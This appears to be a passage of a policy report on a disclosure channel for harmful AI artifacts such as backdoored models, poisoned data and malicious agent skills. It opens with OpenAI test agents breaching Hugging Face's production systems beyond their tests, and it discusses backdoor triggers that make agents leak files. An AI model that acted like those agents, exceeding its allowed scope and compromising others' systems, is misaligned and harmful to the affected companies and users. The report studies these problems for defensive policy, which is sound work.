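| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. |
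| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. |
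| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. |

The date of OpenAI's first contact is uncertain, since *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July.

Hugging Face reported no evidence that public models, datasets or hosted applications were tampered with in the breach, and said it had checked that its own software packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions. The agents also uploaded datasets they had built to attack Hugging Face's servers. They placed a substitute for a trusted file on one of OpenAI's internal servers, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system had run it.

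Hugging Face told the public this without a new body, publishing its findings three days after cutting off the agents and advising users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A members' tier could have helped more with identifying the source. By 16 July, Hugging Face had extracted indicators from a log of more than 17,000 events. On 20 July, it told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. If Hugging Face already had these on 16 July, which the published accounts don't establish, a sharing group could have passed them to OpenAI up to four days sooner.

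That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but it might have limited what followed. On 19 July, agents were still gaining access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and an earlier match could have led OpenAI to stop the tests before then. Hugging Face would also have learned sooner who had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

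Other evidence needed to stay between the two companies. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse its own logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model itself, so the logs and the credentials in them stayed on its own computers.

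The best chance of preventing the breach came earlier, between 6 and 11 July. OpenAI reported the flaw in the package server to JFrog within about a day of discovering the compromise. JFrog's later release notes listed eight CVE IDs credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. There was an established way to report the software flaws to the company that could fix them, but no equivalent for reporting the agents' behaviour. A confidential report that agents were taking over servers during cybersecurity tests could have warned hubs hosting test material to watch for unusual activity and look for exposed credentials. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would have done enough in five days to prevent the breach.

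It is also doubtful that OpenAI would have sent such a report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It now plans to set severity levels at which staff must escalate unexpected model behaviour. Staff could use the same levels to decide when to warn other companies, but OpenAI has committed only to coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

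## Whether a channel would do enough good to be worth building

A sharing group might have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face a few days in July, but one incident doesn't justify a permanent institution. The general argument for a channel has four premises:

1. People reuse AI artifacts so widely that one harmful artifact can reach many users.
2. What one organisation learns about a harmful artifact is useful to others.
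3. That knowledge does not reach them now.
4. The benefits of spreading it exceed the noise, cost and risk.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### How far one harmful artifact can spread

A few models have very many derivatives. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected metadata on 2,556,240 Hugging Face models and linked them to the parent models their publishers had named. The number of direct derivatives per model roughly followed a power law, so most models had few or none. The largest group of connected models contained 43.7% of the network. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of derivatives by February 2026.

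But one backdoor could not reach 43.7% of the network, because the group includes several unrelated base models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and a backdoor passes only from a model to its descendants. *Racing to Release* (2026) gives a better idea of the scale. After excluding repositories that almost nobody used, it counts 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models, an average of about 83 each, all released within a year of their base model.

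How many other models a compromised model can infect also depends on its position in its family. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, describe a family of 147 models that began with IBM's Granite 3.1. Granite had 18 direct derivatives, but only two of those had derivatives of their own. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, fewer than 5% of derived models had any recorded descendants. An attacker who uploads an altered copy from a new account will therefore usually infect no other models. To reach thousands, the attacker would have to compromise a popular base model, directly or by poisoning its training data.

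Downloads are less concentrated than derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting only downloads in a model's first year to exclude automated traffic to old models. No model had more than about 3% of the total. But organisations that repackage other developers' models have become much more important. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data. An attacker could reach more people by hijacking its account than by compromising a typical base model.

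The first premise therefore holds for popular base models and large repackagers, but not for most of the malicious models found so far, which came from obscure accounts.

### Whether warnings lead people to act

Research on ordinary software suggests that publicly disclosing vulnerabilities can speed up fixes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

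Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the same team's figures for 2001 to 2003 and doubted that they showed public pressure working. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws, which found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start without making companies act faster. Attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one.

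Public disclosure speeds up software patches, but it would do less to speed up fixes for harmful artifacts. A publisher who planted a backdoor won't want to fix it, and an honest developer may be unable to. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, notes that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at ordinary tasks, or may be impossible, so companies may leave models with known flaws online. Hubs can delete a file quickly, but they already tend to do so after a private report, so publicity would do little to speed up removal.

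A more relevant finding from Arora and colleagues is that suppliers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them or because they valued its analysis. A coordinator who had tested a suspicious model and knew the large repackagers might also get faster responses. But CERT/CC may have handled flaws that suppliers would have fixed sooner anyway.

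There is less evidence about sharing in confidence, and nobody seems to have measured directly whether joining an ISAC reduces breaches. The nearest study is *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, in which Sunil Wattal and colleagues followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. They compared changes in breach rates between hospitals that joined health information exchanges, which let hospitals share patient records, and those that did not. They used matching and other statistical methods to allow for differences between the groups. One summary reports a 35% reduction in breaches. Another reports a reduction of 1.7 percentage points, or 43%, which implies that about 4% of hospitals would otherwise have had a breach.

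These exchanges carry medical records, not warnings about attackers. Hospitals that joined also installed more security software, which may explain the improvement. The study suggests that joining a well-run network can push members to protect themselves better, but it can't show whether threat warnings help.

Economic theory gives some support to ISACs. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* models competing firms that decide how much to share and how much to spend on security. In the model, sharing more makes security spending more worthwhile, and vice versa. The gains are larger for big firms and in competitive industries. These conditions fit the leading AI developers well, but not a small company that downloads a free model. The theory therefore supports an ISAC for developers more than one for everyone who uses their models.

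### Whether removal by the hub is enough

Copies of a harmful artifact can survive after the original is deleted from its hub, so other people may still need to be told about it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Some copies were in other people's accounts or on separate registries such as Ollama, so deleting the original would not remove them. 10a Labs inferred this from where the copies were and did not track what happened after individual deletions. The uncensored models do what their users want, but copies of a backdoored model could spread in the same way.

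Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a coordinator who could persuade those three publishers to act might get about half of the copies removed. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected.

Software registries provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that a proxy server that distributes Go packages often kept serving malicious ones after their source pages had vanished from GitHub. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a tool that gathers published reports of malicious packages. A search with this tool found more than 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI. Mirrors are copies of the registry that universities and companies run, and PyPI does not formally notify them when it removes a package. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) reports that some mirroring methods may not copy deletions.

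The search of PyPI's mirrors supports the second and third premises. Someone had already identified these packages, but the mirrors still had them, and a collected list was enough to find them.

Datasets can also remain in use after their owners withdraw them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research on three large image collections that remained available on file-sharing sites and in derivatives after withdrawal. Researchers used them in hundreds of published papers in the following months. The owners withdrew them for reasons other than poisoning, but a poisoned dataset could presumably remain available in the same way.

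Deleting an agent skill may not undo its effects either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a skill can add instructions to files that the agent reads at the start of every session, or change the agent's settings to approve dangerous actions in advance. Both changes can remain after the user deletes the skill. Users therefore need to know what the skill did, and they can't learn that from a missing page.

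Removal is still probably the most useful step, because it stops new downloads from the original source. Hubs could also do more by themselves. For example, Hugging Face could publish the hash of each model it removes and the reason, so that other hubs and security companies could search for copies. A shared channel becomes useful when several hubs need to publish such notices in the same format and somebody has to check that other hubs act on them.

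### Few cases, many alerts and the value of prevention

Nobody has confirmed that an attacker planted a learned backdoor in a public model, so a laboratory set up to test for such backdoors might have little to do. Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening, but rely on the disputed DeepSeek claim. Participants in the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues describe were more cautious. They knew that most attacks on AI had happened in research settings, and generally avoided proposing sweeping legal changes. They still wanted people to start developing ways to handle AI vulnerabilities, because they expected attacks to increase.

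Malicious skills are common enough to justify a public list now. The lack of known learned backdoors may reflect how hard they are to detect, but that reasoning could justify unlimited spending on any threat nobody can see. A sensible compromise would be to agree on a procedure and identify a few specialists who could test a suspicious model when one turns up.

Another objection is that security teams already have too many alerts. A list of confirmed harmful artifacts would be much shorter than the CVE list, and a team could confirm that it has a harmful file by matching the hash. Warnings about derivatives would be less reliable, since some derivatives don't inherit the backdoor. The objection is a good reason to send records to scanners that teams already use and to label warnings about untested derivatives clearly.

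It may also be better to spend the money on prevention. The safetensors format prevents pickle attacks, and *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found signs that developers were moving to it. For malicious code in model files, completing that move would probably do more good than any warning system. But a safe format would not have stopped the fake OpenAI repository's setup script, and it does not prevent malicious skills or learned backdoors. Signing has the limits described earlier, and neither measure helps people who have already downloaded a harmful file.

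Publishing a warning can also help attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research in which both disclosing a vulnerability and releasing a patch increased attacks in the short run. This risk is small for a model file that carries malware, because the warning gives other attackers little they can use. For a learned backdoor, the channel can reduce the risk by withholding the trigger.

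It is hard to calculate whether the benefits exceed these costs, even for ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined open records for 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 590 had dates for both exploitation and a patch, and none showed when someone reported the flaw to the supplier. A new channel should record when it received each report, when it warned people and when they removed the artifact, because without those dates nobody will be able to tell whether it worked.

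### Four ways to provide a channel

The first option is to widen CVE. Security teams already use CVE IDs, which is why Palo Alto Networks wants AI threats included. Malicious software has also received CVE IDs before. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found 339 malicious packages in three registries, and three with more than 100,000 installs received CVE IDs. The workshop that Musser and colleagues describe similarly recommended experimenting with existing security processes.

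Harmful artifacts would add few entries to the CVE list, but each might take much longer to assess. The CVE Program would also have to clarify its rules on malice and stop a suspected attacker from being the first to decide whether its own product should get an ID.

A second option is to add AI artifacts to OpenSSF's malicious-package database, which already accepts packages that were malicious from the start. OpenSSF would need to add model files and skills from more registries, and find people to review them. Its public records are unsuitable for unconfirmed suspicions, and it has no way to test for learned backdoors. Speed could also be a problem, since *IntelliRadar* found many malicious packages that databases in the OSV format had not identified promptly.

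IT-ISAC, which has more than 100 members and says a small group of US companies founded it in 2000, argues for using existing ISACs. It sees AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. ISACs are useful partly because their analysts look at all these threats together and tell members which ones matter most. Each sector's ISAC also knows how a threat is likely to affect its members.

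The government already has trusted ways to send sensitive information to ISACs, and it can use them today to send intelligence about AI threats. IT-ISAC discusses those threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and the National Council of ISACs lets sectors exchange information. On this view, a new organisation would spend money duplicating existing work.

IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument is convincing for file hashes and server addresses. The argument is less convincing for backdoored models because IT-ISAC treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers. A backdoored model is a faulty component that the victim installs, and an analyst who understands phishing may not know how to test one.

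Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to lead a dedicated AI-ISAC. Its members would be leading AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. The agencies would share profiles of attackers, undisclosed flaws in AI infrastructure and alerts about attacks in progress. The companies would share incident reports and new attack techniques. Banerjee and Aarne say the centre in the government's AI Action Plan would serve infrastructure operators that use AI, but not the companies that develop it. They also argue that ordinary ISACs focus on conventional cyberattacks, and that the Frontier Model Forum lacks government members and adequate legal protection.

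Competitors who exchange sensitive information may break antitrust law. Existing protections for sharing information about cyber threats may not cover data poisoning, so Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to create an explicit exemption. DHS probably could not do this alone, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce federal antitrust law. Banerjee and Aarne also leave model hubs and ordinary users out of their proposed centre's membership. The centre could warn developers about a poisoned website, but it would be badly placed to deal with malicious skills.

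*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also favours a dedicated body. It draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, who ranked information sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. It argues that existing channels were not built to collect AI incidents, remove sensitive details and share the lessons among competing companies. A few laboratories hold most of the relevant knowledge, and few analysts understand both machine learning and security. Models also change quickly, so a late warning may be useless.

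A single organisation could combine reporting, legal rules, joint responses and contact with government. Gekker and colleagues also suggest smaller steps, such as common definitions of incidents and additions to existing data formats, which would help even without a new body. They warn that the shared data would be a target for attackers, and that some members may take information without contributing any.

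The rankings reflect the opinions of a small group, not measured results. The team disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from other recommendations in the paper, such as security audits, but they don't list information sharing among these. They say ISACs have proved effective in finance, energy and healthcare, but they attribute this to how ISACs are organised and give no figures for breaches prevented.

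| Criterion | Widen CVE | Malicious-package database | Existing ISACs | Dedicated body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Genuine releases that someone has altered | Malicious model files and skills | Hashes, accounts and server addresses | Poisoned data and attacks on developers |
| Who would receive warnings | Anyone who uses CVE data | Anyone whose scanner reads the records | Members | Members, and the public if it also publishes |
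| Confidential sharing | Only during an embargo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for learned backdoors | Depends on the CNA | None at present | Probably little | Possible, if it hires specialists |
| Main change needed | Clearer rules on malice | Coverage of model hubs and skill registries | Hubs as members, and more AI expertise | Money, members and legal protection |
| How soon it could start | Now for some altered releases | Fairly soon | Now | Slowly, judging by the government's AI-ISAC |

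Extending the malicious-package database looks like the best first step, because it would cover the harmful artifacts for which there is the most evidence, at a fairly low cost. Existing ISACs could circulate early warnings while reviewers prepare the public record, and they would be more useful if hubs and large repackagers joined. CVE IDs make sense when an attacker has altered a well-known release.

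Somebody would still have to test suspected backdoors and trace derivatives. A few specialists at CERT/CC could probably do this for much less than a new organisation would cost. The case for a dedicated body would be much stronger if someone confirmed a backdoor in a widely reused model, or if antitrust fears turned out to be stopping developers from warning one another about poisoned data.

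## Who would run it and why anyone would trust it

Whether CERT/CC, OpenSSF or a new body runs the channel, it will need companies to hand over information that could embarrass them, help their rivals or get them sued. Companies will do this only if the law protects them and they trust whoever receives the information.

### What US law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" (ways of detecting or stopping a threat) with each other and with the government. Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act allows. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and the indicators from freedom-of-information requests.

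To keep its protection from lawsuits, a company that sends electronic reports to the government also has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, with a few exceptions. A company that emailed an indicator to the Commerce Department's AI centre instead might lose that protection. The condition does not apply when companies share with each other.

The Act has lapsed twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that Congress revived it until the end of January. After a second, brief lapse, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress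 then used a temporary funding bill to extend the Act past its next expiry date, 30 September 2026.

That extension ends on 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 3 December senators were still negotiating a package that might include the bill, Richman reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants the renewal to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

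The lapses seem to have done little damage to existing groups. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. A new channel for AI artifacts would consist largely of organisations new to sharing.

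If the Act lapses again, companies could rely on an older antitrust policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* (2025) mentions. The statement can reassure companies about those two agencies, but it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

### Whether a trigger or a poisoned dataset is covered

A backdoor's trigger fits the Act's definition of an indicator fairly well. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a method of defeating a security control or a method for the unauthorised remote use of a computer system. A phrase that an attacker emails to an agent to make it send out files is arguably both.

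A poisoned dataset is a harder case because the definition covers only actions, on or through an information system, that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. Text that trains a model to leak files probably qualifies, but text that trains it to praise one political party probably doesn't, because it makes no system less secure. The definition also excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, and someone who posted odd text on their own website could claim that protection.

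Sharing a suspicion also has some legal protection, since an indicator can describe unusual activity that appears to reveal a vulnerability. A vulnerability can be an attribute of a process as well as of software, so a training pipeline that lets in poisoned text might count even if a court decided that model weights are not software.

These readings are untested, and Banerjee and Aarne have good reason to want explicit wording. Still, the current definitions probably cover the poisoning attacks that matter most. Daniel told Roll Call that he could argue they cover much of what AI needs, though he would like Congress to update them. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but MeriTalk's summary mentions only AI that companies deploy for cybersecurity, so the bill may not settle whether poisoned data is covered.

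### Antitrust, trade secrets and defamation

The antitrust exemption does not cover boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. Members of a sharing group could tell each other that a model has a backdoor, and each could then decide to stop hosting it. If the hubs agreed to drop everything from the model's publisher, that could look like a boycott. Pooling the names of companies that had downloaded the model might be the quickest way to reach its users, but because of the limit on customer lists, it would be safer for each hub to contact its own users.

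A company keeps its trade secret protection when it sends an indicator to the government, but the Act also preserves private contracts and other people's trade secrets. Suppose a developer buys a dataset from a contractor under a confidentiality agreement and finds poisoned examples in it. The contractor could argue that sending those examples to rival developers breaks the agreement, and it is unclear whether the Act's bar on lawsuits would defeat that argument. Developers could avoid the problem by writing an exception for security warnings into their data contracts. Mondaq similarly advises companies to look to contract terms when they are unsure that the Act applies.

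An accused publisher might also sue for defamation. The Act's bar on lawsuits is broad enough to include defamation claims, but it protects only the sharing of indicators, and a false report may not describe a threat. It's also uncertain whether the Act protects warnings to the general public.

A dispute over ordinary software illustrates the risk. Enigma Software sued its rival Malwarebytes, whose security program had flagged Enigma's products. In 2023 a US appeals court let a false-advertising claim proceed, partly because "malicious" and "threat" can be factual claims when a security company applies them to a competitor's software. A record that the invented model Harbour-7B sent out files in 94 of 100 runs would be much easier to defend than a statement that its publisher is malicious. The case also suggests that warnings are riskier when they come from a competitor.

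### Members and free riders

No single group of members has all the information a channel needs, and each has a reason to keep some of it back.

| Member | What it could contribute | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Poisoning sources and attacks on training pipelines | Rivals could learn where its data comes from |
| Model hubs and skill registries | Uploader accounts, download records and copies of deleted files | Bad publicity and users' privacy |
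| Cloud firms | Contact with customers who run affected models | Confidentiality terms in customer contracts |
| Companies that use AI | Logs of agents behaving oddly | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Independent researchers | Findings about models that nobody else has examined | Legal threats, and little reward for the work |

Even a company with nothing to hide may prefer to leave the reporting to others. Suppose ten developers each find one poisoned website a year. Reporting a site costs the finder $20,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of the other nine $10,000. If everyone reports, each developer saves $90,000 and spends $20,000, for a net gain of $70,000. But a developer that stays silent while the others report still saves $90,000 and spends nothing. If enough developers free-ride in this way, the reports stop.

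Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a developer that quietly drops a poisoned website from its training data might gain if a competitor keeps using it. But a scandal about one company's backdoored model could put customers off everyone's models, so developers have some shared interest in warning each other.

The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free-riding by requiring its members to contribute. This works for malware because security companies see new samples every day. Harmful models are rare, so a quota would mostly encourage members to submit weak suspicions. Requiring members to answer questions would make more sense. When a tester asks whether anyone hosts a certain file or has seen a certain account, each member should have to reply within a few days.

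A government body could not easily impose either rule. The Act doesn't permit a federal agency to require companies to hand over information, or to refuse to share indicators with a company because it supplies none in return. A private group can set such conditions for its members, which is a reason to have one run the members' tier, even if the government pays for part of it.

Small users would get little directly from a membership group. A school that downloads one model a year won't pay a fee or read weekly bulletins. It would depend on the free public record and on warnings from the hub when a file it downloaded turns out to be harmful. Hubs therefore matter more as members than any individual user does.

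Independent researchers should be able to report without joining or paying, as they can when they request a CVE ID. They also provide a check on the members, because they could still publish a finding if a group of large companies withheld it to protect one of its own. The channel should tell these researchers in advance how long it expects them to wait before publishing.

### NVIDIA's overlapping roles

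NVIDIA publishes models, argues against CVE IDs for most of them, and leads the alliance behind SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incident reports. On 3 September 2026 it also confirmed an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than three million models and that over 200,000 companies use it.

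NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. NDTV notes that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

If the purchase goes ahead and someone then finds a backdoor in an NVIDIA model, NVIDIA would be the model's publisher, own the hub that decides whether to remove it, and lead the alliance behind one of the bodies that might review the case. People could suspect NVIDIA of protecting its own model. If the backdoor were in a competitor's model, the competitor could suspect that NVIDIA had removed the model for commercial reasons. Either suspicion could discourage people from reporting, even if it were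 false.

NVIDIA has offered some safeguards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Hugging Face would continue to support models from every developer and work with a range of cloud services and chips, and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's computing to build on the hub. SAFE's draft principles would keep any single vendor from controlling its governance.

These promises mostly cover access and hardware. They don't settle who decides that a model is harmful, whether the hub publishes its reasons, or who handles complaints about NVIDIA's own models. They could also depend on who runs the company. Huang resigned in mid-November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) describes concern among developers that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026) reports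 that NVIDIA reinstated him after eleven days, following pressure from the White House. Huang told the Senate that President Trump had made no deal for his return, but a foreign publisher might still doubt that a hub owned by NVIDIA would be independent of the US government.

GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft bought in 2018, is a precedent. In March 2021 a researcher posted working attack code there for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and GitHub took it down within hours. Attackers were exploiting the flaws at the time, so GitHub had a good reason to act, but many researchers suspected that it was protecting its owner. The purchase did not ruin GitHub as a place for security work, though GitHub set clear rules only after this dispute. A few months later, after asking for public comments, it rewrote its policy to explain what security research it allows and when it will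 step in.

Hugging Face could publish its rules before the sale closes. The rules should state what evidence leads to removal and require an outside review of any case involving an NVIDIA model. The reviewer should not be a direct competitor, since a rival has the opposite incentive. Finding a reviewer may be hard, because many of the people able to test a large model work for companies that make one. University laboratories and government institutes are the most likely alternatives.

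NVIDIA's involvement also has advantages. It has money and specialists, and it would have a strong commercial interest in keeping malware off a hub it had paid $12.9 billion for. A channel that excluded every company with a conflict of interest would lose most of the expertise it needs. Having companies declare their conflicts and stay out of the affected decisions is more practical. According to SC Media, CISA has proposed something similar for CVE, with the number of conflicts of interest identified and resolved as one possible measure of quality.

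### Who pays

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last minute. O'Flaherty notes that many experts criticised the program as a single point of failure. Nobody had an agreed plan for who would issue new CVE IDs, although software that depends on CVE IDs would not have stopped working immediately.

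Some Board members then announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, which would take over the program and raise money from more than one source. Others want to tie the program more firmly to the government. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to write that role into law through the defence bill. A law would make it harder for officials to abandon the program, though Congress would still have to provide the money. More than a year after the scare, CISA was still the program's only sponsor.

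The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. For years, federal money let thousands of towns, schools and police forces join for free. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from the non-profit's work for this ISAC and a sister centre for election offices, and it let the remaining agreement end that September. The Multi-State ISAC survived by charging fees, but the election centre closed.

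Fees protected the organisation, but they fall hardest on members with the least money and the fewest security staff. Company sponsorship avoids this but brings back conflicts of interest. No source of money is completely safe, so a channel should have several and limit the share that any one of them provides. It should also keep enough in reserve to run for a year after losing its largest funder, since CVE users had only one day's warning of a possible funding lapse in April 2025.

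The records also need a plan in case the body that publishes them closes. If other organisations hold complete copies and have permission to continue the numbering, the record of a backdoored model can remain available. This costs very little compared with testing models.

### Reporting to a government that also regulates

A company might reasonably hesitate to report a problem, such as a possible backdoor in its next model, to a government that could restrict the model. Nextgov reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had suspended its top models after a US export control order.

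The Act gives companies partial protection. Federal, state and local governments may not use indicators that companies share with the federal government to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. But they may use these indicators to inform rules on protecting computer systems from cyber threats, and federal agencies may use them to investigate some crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It is unclear how a court would apply these limits if the government used a report about a backdoor to justify an export order. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company not to rely on the limits.

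Aviation has a solution to the same problem. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA pays for the program and agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

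The comparison has limits. A pilot who files a report can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, which is a strong personal incentive. Reports about AI models would come mostly from companies, and removing a company's name wouldn't do much to hide its identity when only a handful of developers train models of that size. The comparison still shows that the government can pay for a reporting system without running it.

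CERT/CC is the closest equivalent to a disclosure body for AI artifacts. It has no power to regulate anyone and already keeps companies' secrets. But it relies heavily on federal money, so it would need other funders too.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that companies are most willing to involve the government when they are victims. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, but no early warning from OpenAI to outsiders appears in the published accounts. A channel needs reports from companies in OpenAI's position, and a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to get them.

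### Sharing across borders

A purely American channel would leave out many of the people involved. Most derivative models are based on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a backdoor in one of those Qwen models could affect users almost everywhere. The people best placed to investigate it would be in China.

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. They also forbid people from giving details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used by a very large number of websites, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud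 business for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

It's unclear whether these rules apply to model weights, but a Chinese developer would take a risk by assuming they don't. Giving an accused publisher the trigger is therefore risky, because even an innocent publisher may have to pass a working attack to the Chinese state within two days, while the model is still running on thousands of systems elsewhere. The coordinator could reduce this risk by asking hubs to suspend the model first, then sending the publisher the evidence the same day.

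Microsoft, which has faced a similar choice, gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. In 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software at about the time these companies were receiving the details, which led to suspicions of a leak. Microsoft then stopped giving working attack code to participants in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, and sent them written descriptions instead. An AI channel could apply the same rule to triggers, since it depends on a participant's legal duties rather than its nationality.

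Developers outside the US could also distrust Washington. US agencies have an official process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, so a Chinese or European developer could fear that they would treat a trigger sent to them the same way. Many people would also see an American finding against a Chinese model, or a Chinese finding against an American one, as political. At least one of the teams that replicate such a finding should therefore work outside both countries.

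After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents. That channel might carry a warning about a backdoor spreading through both countries' infrastructure, but it would be too slow and too political for a malicious skill with 200 downloads, which one registry can report to another.

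Europe has built alternatives to CVE. In May 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which combines information from several sources and uses CVE IDs alongside its own. GCVE, a system led by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lets approved organisations assign their own identifiers under their own policies. In principle, a European hub or research institute could use GCVE to number backdoored models without waiting for the CVE Program to clarify its rules on malice.

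With this freedom, two organisations could give the same model different identifiers, or one could list a model that another had cleared. Cross-references between records would solve the first problem, but solving the second would require shared standards of evidence, which are harder to agree on than a numbering system.

### Guarding the triggers

A body that tests backdoored models would hold a list of working triggers. That list would be as tempting to attackers as the store of unpatched flaws that Gold Eagle's critics worry about.

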